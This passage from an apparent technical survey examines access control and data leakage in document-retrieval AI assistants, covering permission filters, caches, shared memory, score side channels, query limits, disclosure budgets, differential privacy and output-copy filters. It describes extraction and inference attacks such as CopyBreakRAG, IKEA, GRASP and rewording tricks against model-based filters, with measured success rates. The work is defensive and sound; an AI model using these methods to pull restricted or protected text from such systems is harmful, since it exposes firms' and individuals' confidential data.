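| Permitted questions blocked, out of 128 | About 35 | About 30 |

The two systems differed by only six points in accuracy, but ARBITER let through almost five times as many forbidden questions as the other. Both also failed on about a quarter of the legitimate questions.

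Many of the static filter's mistakes happened because the similarity threshold of 0.5 excluded the relevant spell or because the model answered from what it had learned about the game in training, not because of permission errors. A firm's private documents are much less likely to be in a model's training data, so a static filter should do better on them than it did in this test.

An attacker can also exploit ARBITER's errors by rewording a question. If each version had an independent 9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten versions would succeed is 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a question that fails once may keep failing. But the model could make a new error on each rewording, whereas a filter based on labels would make the same decision every time.

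Other systems of this kind have similar error rates. In *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues used models to find the owner and security level of 167 project posters, some of which showed the level only as an image. The models' permission decisions were 93% accurate overall but only 78% for images. Liu and colleagues cite an enterprise filter that caught only 74% of confidential requests when users left out the name of the project they were asking about, as an attacker easily could.

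ARBITER lets an administrator change a role by rewriting its description, but Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet accurate enough to deploy. A firm could use such a model to suggest labels for a person to approve, or as an extra check after a static filter. The firm should not let the model grant access that a label denies.

### How a correct rule fails

A correct access rule gives the wrong result if the system applies it to the wrong identity. An assistant may connect to the store through one service account that can read everything. The database then checks the assistant's permissions instead of the warehouse worker's, and returns the managers' chunk. Row-level security does not solve this by itself. PostgreSQL exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner from these rules, so an application that connects as the owner bypasses them.

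Arceo and Narsing describe the same problem in agents, which are AI systems that choose and use tools. An agent often calls a tool with its own credentials, which may give access to far more than the user is allowed to see. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that some agents act with a user's credentials, some with their own, and some as automations that one user builds and others share. If a manager shares an automation with warehouse staff and it runs with the manager's permissions, the staff may be able to search the manager's documents. To prevent this, the application has to pass the current user's identity with every request, and the database or tool has to check it.

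A cache can leak a restricted answer even when the original permission check worked. Suppose a manager asks when the firm can double a redundancy payment, and the system saves the answer under the wording of the question. If a warehouse worker later asks the same question, the system returns the manager's answer without searching or checking permissions. The cache has to record the permissions behind each answer and reuse the answer only for users who have them. *Systematization of Knowledge* suggests not sharing caches between users, which is simpler but saves less computing.

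Assistants often cite their sources, and a citation may contain a document's identifier. If the system has a function that opens documents by identifier, and only the search checks permissions, a user can get the text through that function. In Arceo and Narsing's experiment, a filter in the client, the program on the user's side, also reduced leaks to zero, but a user who altered the client could call the unfiltered search. The server therefore has to check permissions in every function that returns text.

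Labels can be out of date. When an index holds copies of each document's permissions, as Azure AI Search does, a change to the original has no effect on searches until the copy is updated. If the firm updates its index every night, someone who loses access to a file at nine in the morning can still question the assistant about it for the rest of the day. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between related updates in their two-part system, but their software made one update straight after the other. Labels are also slow to correct in bulk, because a change of policy may require new labels on every affected chunk.

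The firm could instead keep permissions in a separate service and consult it for each question. OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, has a guide to using it with any vector database. This avoids copying permissions to every chunk, but the application still has to report each change to the service. Permission checks also can't detect a label that was wrong from the start.

Some systems add a knowledge graph to the similarity search. They find a matching chunk and then follow its links to related people, projects and documents. A worker's question might match an open notice that names the personnel director, and the director's entry might link to the managers' policy. If the system checks permission only for the notice, it gives the linked policy to the model.

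Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every link. According to Liu and colleagues, it reduced a measure of leaks from 0.95 to zero. But defences of this type became vulnerable again when 5–10% of the labels were wrong.

Deleting a document can leave its embeddings behind. Many vector indexes only mark a deleted entry so that searches skip it, because removing it would break the links around it. Liu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an attacker partly recovered text from such entries, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.207, where 1 would mean a perfect copy. The score fell to zero when the operator encrypted the embeddings and changed the keys. Rebuilding the index also removes the entries. This attack requires access to the index itself, but an employee with an ordinary account can retrieve text from a deleted file if the operator leaves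 its chunks in the search.

### Memory shared between conversations

An assistant that saves notes from its conversations has to protect those notes as well as the documents. After a manager discusses the doubled payment, the assistant might save the note "Redundancy offers can go up to twice the standard rate." If every user's session draws on the same notes, a warehouse worker can receive that sentence even though the permission check on the personnel policy worked correctly.

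Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations separately for each tenant. Managers and warehouse staff within one firm would still share a memory, so the firm needs a separate memory for each user or a label on each note in the shared one. A note, like a summary, needs the strictest label of any text that went into it.

Arceo and Narsing also recommend checking permission at every turn of a conversation. If a manager moves to another job halfway through, the earlier messages may still contain text from documents the manager can no longer open. Checking only new searches would not remove that text, so the system has to check the saved text again, or start a new conversation whenever someone's permissions change.

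Memory can also change the permissions themselves. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies agents that keep records of what people have authorised them to do. A summary might turn a colleague's remark into an approval. The paper tests a filter that keeps an authorisation record only if every source it cites exists, is visible at that point, and comes from someone entitled to give permission.

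This removed most of the records that claimed authority from the wrong person, but it missed records that named the right person and changed the meaning of what they had said. For example, a director's permission to use the Leeds figures "for this report" might be recorded as permission to use them generally. A permission system avoids both errors if it looks up the current rule each time instead of relying on the agent's notes.

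### Leaks without retrieval

A user can sometimes learn about a restricted document from clues such as the number of results, even when the system returns none of its text. If a system normally returns five chunks but returns only one for a question about closing the Leeds office, post-filtering may have removed the other four. The user would notice the drop only if the assistant lists its sources or shows the count. Filtering before the search avoids this clue because other permitted chunks fill the empty places.

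Relevance scores can reveal more. Keyword search engines give rare words more weight than common ones. A widely used formula for the weight of a word is

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If the engine counts restricted documents too, they affect the scores of the documents that a user can read.

Suppose an open memo mentions Leeds once and Truro once, and no other document the worker can read mentions either. In an index of 10,000 documents, each word should have a weight of 8.80 if no restricted document mentions it. If three restricted documents also mention Leeds, its weight falls to 7.71. A search for "Leeds" will then give the memo a lower score than a search for "Truro", and the worker can conclude that restricted documents mention Leeds.

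*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes earlier work that used such statistics to test whether chosen words appeared in restricted documents. It then shows how to amplify the leak from scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines. It also covers ordinary databases, where an attacker can find an exact value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If each query shows whether a hidden salary is above or below a chosen figure, 20 queries are enough to identify one value among a million.

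An attacker who sees only an assistant's answers cannot use most of these methods, so operators should not display scores or the number of results before filtering. Similarity search leaks less through its scores than keyword search does, because the cosine similarity between a question and a chunk does not depend on the other documents in the store. Systems that combine the two need more care, and can use separate indexes so that each has its own statistics.

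Timing is harder to hide, but the model's slow, variable responses partly mask it. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, filtering took between 0.7 and 3 milliseconds, while complete answers took several seconds and varied widely. A cached answer is much easier to notice because it arrives almost at once, which suggests that someone else has asked the same question. *Systematization of Knowledge* cites an experiment in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared service with no obvious bug.

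### Text that the user may retrieve

Even a perfect permission check blocks only text that the user may not retrieve, so it doesn't protect query-only documents, whose text the user may retrieve. In the extraction experiments with CopyBreakRAG and SNAPRAG, the attackers were allowed to query the whole knowledge base, so a permission check would have approved every chunk they collected.

Permissions can still limit the damage. If an employee's job requires 2,000 of the 50,000 chunks in a store, restricting the account to those chunks prevents the employee, or anyone who steals the password, from retrieving the other 96%.

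Permitted documents can also reveal confidential information when combined. For example, an open staff list might show that the Leeds payroll team has one member, and an open budget might give the team's total pay. An assistant that retrieves both can work out that person's salary, even though each document is labelled correctly and the user is allowed to read both.

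## Setting query limits and disclosure budgets

The operator of a query-only assistant can limit how much text people collect by capping the number of questions each user may send, or by setting a disclosure budget for each document.

### The fewest queries that could copy a document

Suppose that an assistant retrieves k chunks per query and stops each answer at A tokens. To copy every word of a document with N chunks and D tokens, an attacker needs at least

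minimum number of queries = the larger of N ÷ k and D ÷ A, rounded up

The first figure follows because one query can add at most k new chunks to the prompt, and the second because each answer can contain at most A tokens of the document.

For example, a query-only manual of 15,000 tokens (about 11,000 words), split into chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128, has 39 chunks by the earlier formula. If the system returns five chunks per query, the attacker needs at least eight queries to retrieve them all. If the system also limits answers to 500 tokens, the attacker needs at least 30 queries to receive all the text. An employee allowed 100 queries a day could therefore copy the manual in one day and have 70 queries left.

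In this example the answer cap determines the minimum number of queries, so reducing k from five to two would not change it. Halving the answer cap would raise the minimum to 60 queries, still less than a day's allowance. Without an answer cap, eight queries could be enough. Some assistants also run several searches per message, so a limit on messages allows more retrieval than it appears to.

A publisher with 1,000 such manuals is better protected, because copying them all takes at least 30,000 queries. At 100 queries a day per account, that would take one account 300 days, or twenty accounts 15 days.

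| Limit per account | One manual | 1,000 manuals, one account | 1,000 manuals, twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queries a minute | 3 minutes | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 100 queries a day | Less than a day | 300 days | 15 days |
| 20 queries a day | 2 days | 4 years | 75 days |
| 1 query a day | 30 days | 82 years | 4 years |

A query limit can delay the copying of a collection, but it barely protects a single document. To make copying one manual take a month, the publisher would have to limit each subscriber to one question a day. The delay also matters less if some manuals are worth more than others, because an attacker can copy the valuable ones first. After ten days at 100 queries a day, an attacker with one account could have at most 3.3% of the collection's text, but that could be 33 complete manuals of their choice.

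### Why attackers need more than the minimum

An attacker reaches the minimum only if every query returns k chunks that no earlier query returned. Even a system that picked chunks at random would produce some repeats. If each query returned k of the N chunks, all equally likely, then after Q queries

expected share of chunks found = 1 − (1 − k ÷ N)^Q

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, each query returned three of 100 chunks, and the attacker could send 200 queries. Finding every chunk would take at least 34 queries, and 200 random retrievals would find 99.8% of them. CopyBreakRAG, run without prior knowledge of the documents, found 60–78%, which random retrieval would reach in 30 to 50 queries. The attack that sends a fixed list of unrelated questions found 8–19%, which random retrieval would reach in three to seven queries.

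The gap arises because the system retrieves chunks by meaning. Edge queries bring back duplicates, and some chunks resemble so many questions that they keep returning, while others rarely rank in the top three for any query. Jiang and colleagues found that the fixed questions and the embedding-guided search yielded almost no new text after about 100 queries, so a limit of 150 would have made little difference to either attack.

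SNAPRAG, the attack that alters recovered text, was closer to random retrieval in efficiency. To recover half of each collection, it needed three to seven times as many queries as random retrieval would have needed, based on the query counts Coşğun and colleagues report. Two of their tests returned five chunks per query, as the publisher's system does. At the rates in those tests, recovering half of the 39,000 chunks in the 1,000 manuals would take roughly 18,000 to 37,000 queries, or six months to a year for one account making 100 queries a day.

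The same inefficiency protects a single manual much less. Chunks from other manuals may also take up places in the results, so an attacker would probably need well over eight queries to retrieve all 39 chunks. But even an attack that needed ten times the overall minimum of 30 queries would take three days.

### A rate limit under attack

In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a rate limit on a Graph RAG system. Such a system stores its knowledge as a network of people and things with the relations between them, and retrieves a connected part of the network for each question. Their attack, GRASP, is designed to recover all the relations of one person or thing, such as which payments an employee can approve.

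Song and colleagues built the network from 5,000 company emails and chose 50 targets. They limited each user to ten queries a minute and blocked any query nearly the same as another in a window of five. The attacker kept to the limit and put ordinary questions between the attack queries. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of reported relations that were correct with the share of true relations found. GRASP scored 66.1 without a defence and 65.2 with the limits.

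This test was easy for the attacker because GRASP sends at most ten queries per target and could have sent them all within a minute. A much tighter limit would not have helped much either, since GRASP still scored 63.2 in a separate test that allowed only three queries per target. Song and colleagues conclude that such controls "mainly delay reconstruction".

The delay is longer for an attacker who wants the whole network. In another test, the attacker did not know whom to target and used 29 queries to collect 779 candidate names, of which 700 were real. Sending ten queries about each candidate would take 13 hours at ten queries a minute, or 78 days at 100 a day. A daily limit would therefore have given the network some protection, but it would not have protected an employee whose name the attacker already had.

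For RAG systems that retrieve chunks, the evidence on query limits is mostly indirect. Neither the four defences in the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues nor the remedies that Jiang and colleagues suggest include a query limit. However, most extraction experiments stop after a fixed number of queries, so they show roughly what an attacker could obtain under a limit of that size. CopyBreakRAG extracted most of a 100-chunk knowledge base with 200 queries, which would take two days under a limit of 100 queries a day.

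### Counting what each user has received

The simplest disclosure budget counts the distinct chunks that each user receives. For every user and document, the system keeps a list of the chunks that it has already put into a prompt for that user. When a new question retrieves a chunk, the system checks the list:

1. If the chunk is already on the list, the model may receive it again at no cost, since the user could have copied it the first time.
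2. If the chunk is new and the user has budget left, the system adds it to the list and gives it to the model.
3. If the chunk is new and the budget is spent, the system withholds it.

The system must update the list before it answers. Otherwise, an attacker could send many questions at once, and each would pass the check against the same unspent budget.

With a budget of B chunks, each L tokens long, the largest share of a document that one user can receive is

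largest share = B × L ÷ D

A budget of eight chunks exposes at most 8 × 512 ÷ 15,000, or about 27%, of the 15,000-token manual, and only if the chunks come from separate parts of it. Eight consecutive chunks overlap, so they cover only 3,200 tokens, or 21%, but they give the attacker one unbroken passage of about 2,400 words.

Unlike a daily query limit, a permanent budget does not weaken over time, because an attacker who has used it up gains nothing by waiting or asking more questions. But honest users can also use it up quickly. If each question retrieves five chunks from a different part of the manual, the eight-chunk budget allows only one full answer.

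| Budget per user | Largest share of the manual | Questions answered in full if each needs five new chunks | Fewest accounts that could obtain everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14% | 0 | 10 |
| 8 chunks | 27% | 1 | 5 |
| 16 chunks | 55% | 3 | 3 |
| 39 chunks | 100% | 7 | 1 |

An operator could make the budget last longer by counting only the chunks that appear in an answer. A model that receives five chunks may use only one to answer an ordinary question, so a budget of eight chunks might cover eight questions. But it is hard to tell which chunks the model used. If the system relies on the model's citations, an attacker may get the model to use a chunk without citing it, and a search for copied words will miss a paraphrase. Counting every chunk in the prompt avoids both errors, and re-ranking can reduce the number counted.

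### Several accounts

Five accounts limited to eight chunks each can receive 40 chunks in total, which is enough to obtain all 39 chunks of the manual if at most one is a duplicate. If each account received eight chunks at random, five accounts would together hold about 68% of the chunks and ten would hold about 90%. An attacker can do better than random by sharing the chunks already found between accounts and directing each account to a different chapter.

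The budget therefore limits an attacker only as far as the operator can link accounts to people. In a firm, each employee usually has one account, so an attacker would need colleagues' help or passwords to exceed the budget. On a public service where anyone can register with an email address, one person can open five accounts in a few minutes. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows for AI services in general that an operator cannot tell from requests alone which accounts are pooling their answers, so it needs a reliable way to link identities or has to make new ones hard to get.

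A publisher could give one budget to each paying customer instead of each login. All the employees of a subscribing firm would then share that budget, and extra logins would not increase it. A firm could likewise give each department a budget for a sensitive manual. A shared budget has to be larger than an individual one to cover ordinary use, so one dishonest employee could extract more text than an individual budget would allow. That person could also use up the budget and leave colleagues unable to ask anything.

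### Resets, copies and new versions

Operators may want budgets to start again after a while, because employees forget answers and need to ask about new problems. If the system clears its list of chunks on the first of each month, an attacker with an eight-chunk budget can have the whole manual in five monthly allowances. In general,

number of budget periods needed = N ÷ B, rounded up

*Big Bird* (2025), a paper on privacy budgets for web advertising, discusses a similar problem. A cap on how much budget a website can use in a short period stops sudden bursts but not a site that spreads its use over time. Lengthening the period catches slower attacks, but an attacker can then exhaust the cap and shut out everyone else who depends on it.

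The operator of a document assistant can avoid some of this by permanently keeping the list of chunks each user has received. An employee who has forgotten an answer can then retrieve the same chunks again without using up any of the budget. Users who need more can request an extension, which a person can approve. An automatic reset gives the same extension to everyone, including an attacker who is willing to wait.

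Disclosure budgets can reset by accident when the operator changes the chunk length. The software may split the manual again and give every chunk a new identifier. The old list of chunks each user has received then matches none of the new ones, so every user has a full budget again. Recording the token ranges each user has received, such as 3,841 to 4,352, prevents this as long as the text stays the same.

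Nearly identical copies of a document cause a similar problem. Suppose the store holds a draft of the manual, the final version and three later editions. If each has its own budget, one account could take eight chunks from each and assemble most of the text. The operator should give all the versions one shared budget, or keep only the current edition in the index.

### Readers who need the whole document

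An engineer who repairs a machine may have good reason to ask about every chapter of its manual over a year. The engineer would then receive the same chunks as an attacker, so a budget that only counts chunks cannot allow one and stop the other. If the engineer is entitled to all the text, the simplest solution is to let them open the manual. The budget can then stay low for people who need only an occasional answer.

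Requests for a summary are harder because the model needs to read most of the manual. A single request might put all 39 chunks into the prompt and use almost five times an eight-chunk budget, even though the summary might reveal very little of the wording. The operator could write a summary in advance and store it as a separate document with its own permissions, so the assistant can answer without retrieving the manual.

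The scheme doesn't work for short documents. An eight-chunk budget lets a user retrieve all of any document of up to 3,200 tokens, including the redundancy procedure in the earlier example, which has only four chunks. A 27% budget would allow only one of those four chunks, so an employee who asked how to appeal could not then find out when payment follows. For documents this short, an operator has to choose between giving useful answers and withholding most of the text.

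### Facts that fit in one chunk

A disclosure budget limits how much text a user can retrieve, but a secret may be very short. The sentence that lets managers double a redundancy payment is in one chunk of the personnel policy. An employee can retrieve that chunk with the first question, so even a budget of one chunk per document would not protect it.

Query limits fail because these attacks need few queries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an attacker recovered close to half of the hidden facts with only three queries. Establishing that a document exists also takes few. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents a membership inference attack that uses about five queries per document and compares it with an earlier method that uses roughly 30. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker could test 20 documents with the newer method and three with the older one.

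An operator who wants to hide a particular fact should remove it from the text the assistant can search, or use a permission label to restrict access to the chunk containing it. Query limits and disclosure budgets are better suited to a publisher whose loss grows with the amount of text copied.

### What a refusal reveals

Researchers studied a similar problem in statistical databases decades before RAG. Users of these databases may ask for totals and averages but not for individual records. Answers that are harmless alone can reveal an individual's data when combined. For example, someone who learns a team's total pay and the total without Cara can subtract to find Cara's salary.

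One response is query auditing, in which software compares each new question with those the user has already asked. Shmatikov explains in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, that the software has to decide whether the answer would reveal something forbidden when combined with all the earlier answers. If so, it replies "Denied". In offline auditing, the software instead checks a finished set of questions and answers, so it detects a breach only after it has happened.

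*Simulatable Auditing*, a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, points out that refusing a query can reveal the information the refusal was meant to protect. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara earn different salaries, and a user learns that the highest is £90,000. The user then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries. If it is also £90,000, the auditor, which decides whether to answer each query, can answer without revealing any one person's salary. If it is lower, an answer would show that Cara earns £90,000, so the auditor refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, the user can infer Cara's salary from the refusal.

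The paper's remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to respond without looking at the true answer. The auditor may use only the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the user already knows. It would refuse the question about Ann and Ben whatever the answer was, and the user could have predicted the refusal. However, it also refuses some questions it could safely have answered.

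A plain query limit meets this standard because its refusals depend only on how many questions the user has sent, but a disclosure budget does not, because its refusals depend on which hidden chunks match the question. Suppose an employee has used up the budget for a file on the closure of the Leeds office. If the assistant replies that the employee has reached the limit for that document, the employee learns that the new question also matched it. By trying different names and dates, the employee could find out more about what the file covers without receiving any more of its text.

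The assistant could avoid giving this clue by replying as it does when the search finds nothing, but honest users would then sometimes wrongly conclude that the firm has no rule on a subject. A vaguer message that covers both cases, such as "I can't provide more on this", would mislead fewer people. The message would still be a clue if the assistant answered unrelated questions differently.

Text is also harder to audit than numbers. Software can calculate whether a series of totals determines one salary, but no comparable calculation shows what a reader could infer from 20 paragraphs. Counting chunks is a rough substitute, since it measures how much text a user has received but ignores its meaning.

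### Adding noise to the answers

A statistical database can also protect its records by adding random errors, or noise, to its answers. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the database, preventing a breach takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless (summarised in Dwork and Nissim, *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*). Modest noise can therefore be enough if the query limit is small compared with the number of records.

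The theorem concerns numerical answers, so an operator can't use it to set a safe number of questions for a document assistant. An employee can't use a slightly wrong appeal deadline the way a researcher can use a slightly wrong average.

Differential privacy turns the idea of noise into a budget. A system is differentially private if adding or removing any one document changes the probability of every possible answer by only a limited factor. In its simplest form, the condition is

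P(answer with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without the document)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, an answer is equally likely with or without the document, so it reveals nothing about it. As ε grows, the answers may depend more on any one document.

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies differential privacy to single questions. Its system uses the privacy budget only for the words of an answer that need the private documents, and an ordinary language model supplies the rest. With ε of about 10, its answers were better than those of a model without documents. But the budgets of separate questions add up, so 100 questions at ε = 10 would total ε = 1,000, which gives almost no privacy guarantee.

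*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this total by giving each document its own budget and deducting from it only when a question retrieves that document. Its basic method, MuRAG, first excludes documents with too little budget left, then keeps those whose similarity to the question is above a threshold. It answers from the best of these and deducts from the budget of every document it kept, including any it did not use. Once a document's budget is used up, no later question can retrieve it.

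In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question. With a total ε of about 10 and sets of 100 unrelated questions, the models in most cases gave better answers than they did without retrieval. The method worked because most documents were relevant to only one or two of the questions.

Related questions use up the budget for the same documents. Wu and colleagues measured what share of the documents retrieved by MuRAG were among the 50 most relevant. It was 72–79% for the two sets of unrelated questions but only 18% for a set in which groups of questions concerned the same people and things. A second version of MuRAG, which sets a new threshold for each question, raised the 18% to 41%. They add that if a user repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest letting the system reuse its earlier answers, which uses no further budget because those answers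 are already public.

Each document has one budget shared by all users, so a user cannot get more by opening extra accounts or cooperating with others. But this makes the method a poor fit for a query-only manual. With one use per document, the first employee to ask about redundancy would make the redundancy policy unavailable to the whole firm. Allowing five uses would help a little but multiply the total ε by five. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) found that its method worked best when enough documents contained parts of the answer. Thousands of patient records may bear on the usual treatment for a cough, but a firm's rule on appeals may be in only one file.

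An ε of 10 also protects long passages far better than short facts. With this setting, access to a document can multiply the chance of a given output by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a model without the document had one chance in 10²⁰ of producing a particular 20-word sentence, its chance with the document would still be negligible. But if the secret is a deadline that the model would guess correctly one time in 20, multiplying by 22,000 gives a figure above 1, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the chance of disclosure.

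Wu and colleagues tested their system against membership inference, using an attack that uses 30 questions about each document, but did not test whether an attacker could copy text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored about 0.6 against an unprotected system and about 0.5 against theirs. Since the attack was only slightly better than guessing against the unprotected system, the test provides little evidence about how well theirs resists stronger attacks.

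Some systems instead give each account its own differential-privacy guarantee, but cooperating accounts can still combine what they learn. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* analyses systems that add noise to the similarity scores before choosing chunks. It proves that the combined leakage of several cooperating accounts grows with the square root of their number. By that rule, 25 accounts would leak about five times as much as one, whereas under a chunk budget they could collect up to 25 times as much text.

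## Limiting what the answer reveals

To protect a query-only document, an operator also has to control what the model does with the text it receives. When an employee asks how to appeal against redundancy, the model receives chunk 3 of the redundancy procedure. A good answer gives the five-day deadline without reproducing the passage. The operator can try to get such answers by instructing the model, editing its output, or changing the documents before indexing them.

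### Instructions to summarise or not to quote

The easiest control to add is a sentence or two in every prompt. The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues included two such instructions, one not to reveal private text and one to summarise only what the question requires from the documents. The summary instruction can also stop a query unrelated to the documents from extracting their text, because the model has nothing relevant to summarise.

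The summary instruction made answers less similar to the source for all six attacks. The instruction not to reveal text worked against most of them but not IKEA, whose ordinary-looking questions rarely lead the model to refuse. Qi and colleagues also tried the summary instruction on medical texts in two other languages. The scores below measure shared wording, with 100 meaning a perfect copy.

| Attack | Chinese, no defence | Chinese, summary | Vietnamese, no defence | Vietnamese, summary |
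|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | 60.7 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Embedding-guided search | 53.4 | 20.8 | 99.0 | 12.9 |
| IKEA | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The same instruction almost eliminated copying in Vietnamese, but more than half of the copying remained in one of the Chinese tests. An operator should therefore test an instruction in every language the assistant supports.

### Filters that compare the answer with the source

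A filter is separate software that compares the model's answer with the source text. If it finds a match, it can delete the matching words, block the answer or ask the model to write another. A filter that looks only for exact matches is weak and can miss reformatted output. When Jiang and colleagues added one, CopyBreakRAG's recovery of a Harry Potter text fell only from 81% to 80% with one language model and from 80% to 79% with another.

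A better filter converts both texts to a common form before comparing them, so that differences in layout don't matter. Liu and colleagues compared this filter with an exact-match filter on documents that an attacker had copied in altered form. The exact-match filter missed 96% of the copying on one model and all of it on another, while the filter that converted the texts missed none.

Their filter removes any sequence of eight words that also appears in a protected source. If the assistant tells an employee, "You have five days to appeal to the personnel director," the filter deletes the last eight words, which also appear in chunk 3, and leaves "You have". If the assistant instead says that the deadline for an appeal is five days, no eight-word sequence matches, so the filter removes nothing and the employee learns the deadline.

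Such deletions did little harm to ordinary answers. Across four models, the filter changed between 7% and 17% of these answers, but the average score against the expected answer fell by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An attacker can also collect a passage in pieces over several answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with four-turn conversations. A filter that checked each answer separately missed copying in one of 39 documents on one model and four of 52 on another, while a filter that checked everything released during the conversation missed none. An attacker might evade the second filter by starting a new conversation, so the operator should keep a record of what has been released to each user across conversations, as with a disclosure budget.

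The filter also has to act before the user sees the text, but many assistants display words as the model writes them. With an eight-word filter, the assistant has to hold back the latest seven words until the filter has checked whether the next one completes a match.

### What an attacker learns when copying stops

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a filter that stops copying also protects facts. They used four language models and 192 documents, some from Wikipedia and some scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions that the attacker did not see, and the answers were the hidden facts.

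The attacker had three queries and could adapt each one to earlier answers, refusals and deletions. The researchers counted the hidden facts in the answers and tested whether software could identify the source document from the answer.

On Qwen3-8B, the main model, the attacker copied at least one 20-token span from 72.5% of the documents when there were no controls. The filter reduced this to zero. The table shows what the attacker still learned, with 95% intervals in brackets.

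| Controls | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% (45.8–73.3) | 25.0% (12.5–40.0) |
| Filter | 48.3% (36.7–60.8) | 42.5% (27.5–57.5) |
| Filter and summary instruction | 39.2% (27.5–50.8) | 40.0% (25.0–55.0) |
| Filter and permission check | 22.5% (13.3–31.7) | 20.0% (7.5–32.5) |
| All three | 27.5% (16.6–39.2) | 30.0% (15.0–45.0) |

These figures cover only the 40 documents that the search retrieved, so they show what happens once an attacker has reached the right document. With three facts per document, the attacker recovered 58 of 120 facts with the filter and 72 without it. The filter therefore stopped all copying of long passages but reduced the number of facts recovered by only about a fifth.

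The intervals for source identification overlap, so the rise from 25% to 42.5% is not good evidence that filtering makes a document easier to identify. The permission check lowered both measures by removing documents the user was not allowed to query, so it would not help with a query-only document.

On Qwen3-8B with the filter, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after the third and last. The jump suggests that the content of the third query mattered more than the number of queries. A test with only one query would have made the filter look almost perfect.

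The model might have known some of these facts from its training, especially those from Wikipedia. With the filter on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but 24.4% of those from scientific papers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the attack with the target document removed. They used 80 documents that users were allowed to ask about but not quote. On Qwen3-8B, an attacker with up to seven queries recovered 43 percentage points more of the facts when the document was present, so most of what leaked came from the documents.

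This experiment also tested two instructions, one to summarise and one not to reveal the documents' contents. The table shows the change each instruction made, in percentage points, after the subtraction.

| Model | Summary: copying | Summary: facts | Not to reveal: copying | Not to reveal: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −36.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 | +2.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | −28.7 | +0.4 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
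| Qwen2.5-3B | −42.5 | 0.0 | +11.2 | +1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −32.5 | +6.7 | +3.8 | −5.4 |

The instruction to summarise greatly reduced copying on every model, while the instruction not to reveal the contents increased it on Qwen2.5-3B. Neither instruction had a clear effect on the recovery of facts, as all the intervals include zero. In the planned main comparison, with three queries on Qwen3-8B, summarising changed the recovery of facts by −0.4 points (−8.3 to 7.5).

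Summarising also lowered the scores for ordinary questions by 4 to 8 points out of 100, although this measure penalises long answers even when they are correct. On a measure that depends less on length, Qwen2.5-3B lost 23 points, while the other models changed by less than five. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding the summary instruction to the filter reduced the attacker's recovery of facts from 31.7% to 14.2%, perhaps partly because the model had become worse at answering any question. The instruction not to reveal the documents barely reduced answer quality, but it also gave little protection.

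The automatic count of facts probably understates the leakage. Two people rated 144 answers against their sources, and the automatic count detected only 52% of the cases in which they saw some recovery. They also judged that half of the answers without controls revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with 31% with a summary instruction, 19% with the filter and 11% with both. The filter looks better on this measure than in the three-query attack because an answer can disclose one important fact without revealing much of the document.

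### Knowledge from ordinary questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains how IKEA chooses its ordinary-looking questions. The attack starts from the subject of the knowledge base, such as employment rules, and has a language model list related keywords. The model then writes a question around one of them. If the assistant refuses to answer, or the question is unrelated to the documents, the attack becomes less likely to choose similar keywords.

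After a useful answer, IKEA picks a new keyword that is related to the answer but as different as possible from the question. If q is the question, y the answer and s the similarity between two embeddings, it chooses the keyword w that

minimises s(w, q), subject to s(w, y) ≥ γ × s(q, y)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the new keyword may be from the answer. For example, a question about challenging a redundancy might produce an answer that mentions the personnel director, and the next question could be about the director's powers. IKEA abandons this line of questioning when the questions or answers start to repeat.

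Wang and colleagues tested the attack against a filter that blocked any answer with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the source, the same cut-off that Coşğun and colleagues use to count a chunk as recovered. The attacker could ask 256 questions. Efficiency, like the benchmark's retrieval score, is the share of places in the search results that yielded a new document.

| Documents | Efficiency without filter | Efficiency with filter | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) with filter | Similarity of meaning with filter |
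|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | 87% | 85% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Harry Potter questions and answers | 67% | 68% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Pokémon entries | 61% | 58% | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The filter had almost no effect on IKEA, because IKEA's answers shared too little wording with the source to trigger it. It reduced the efficiency of embedding-guided search from 27–41% to 0–4%.

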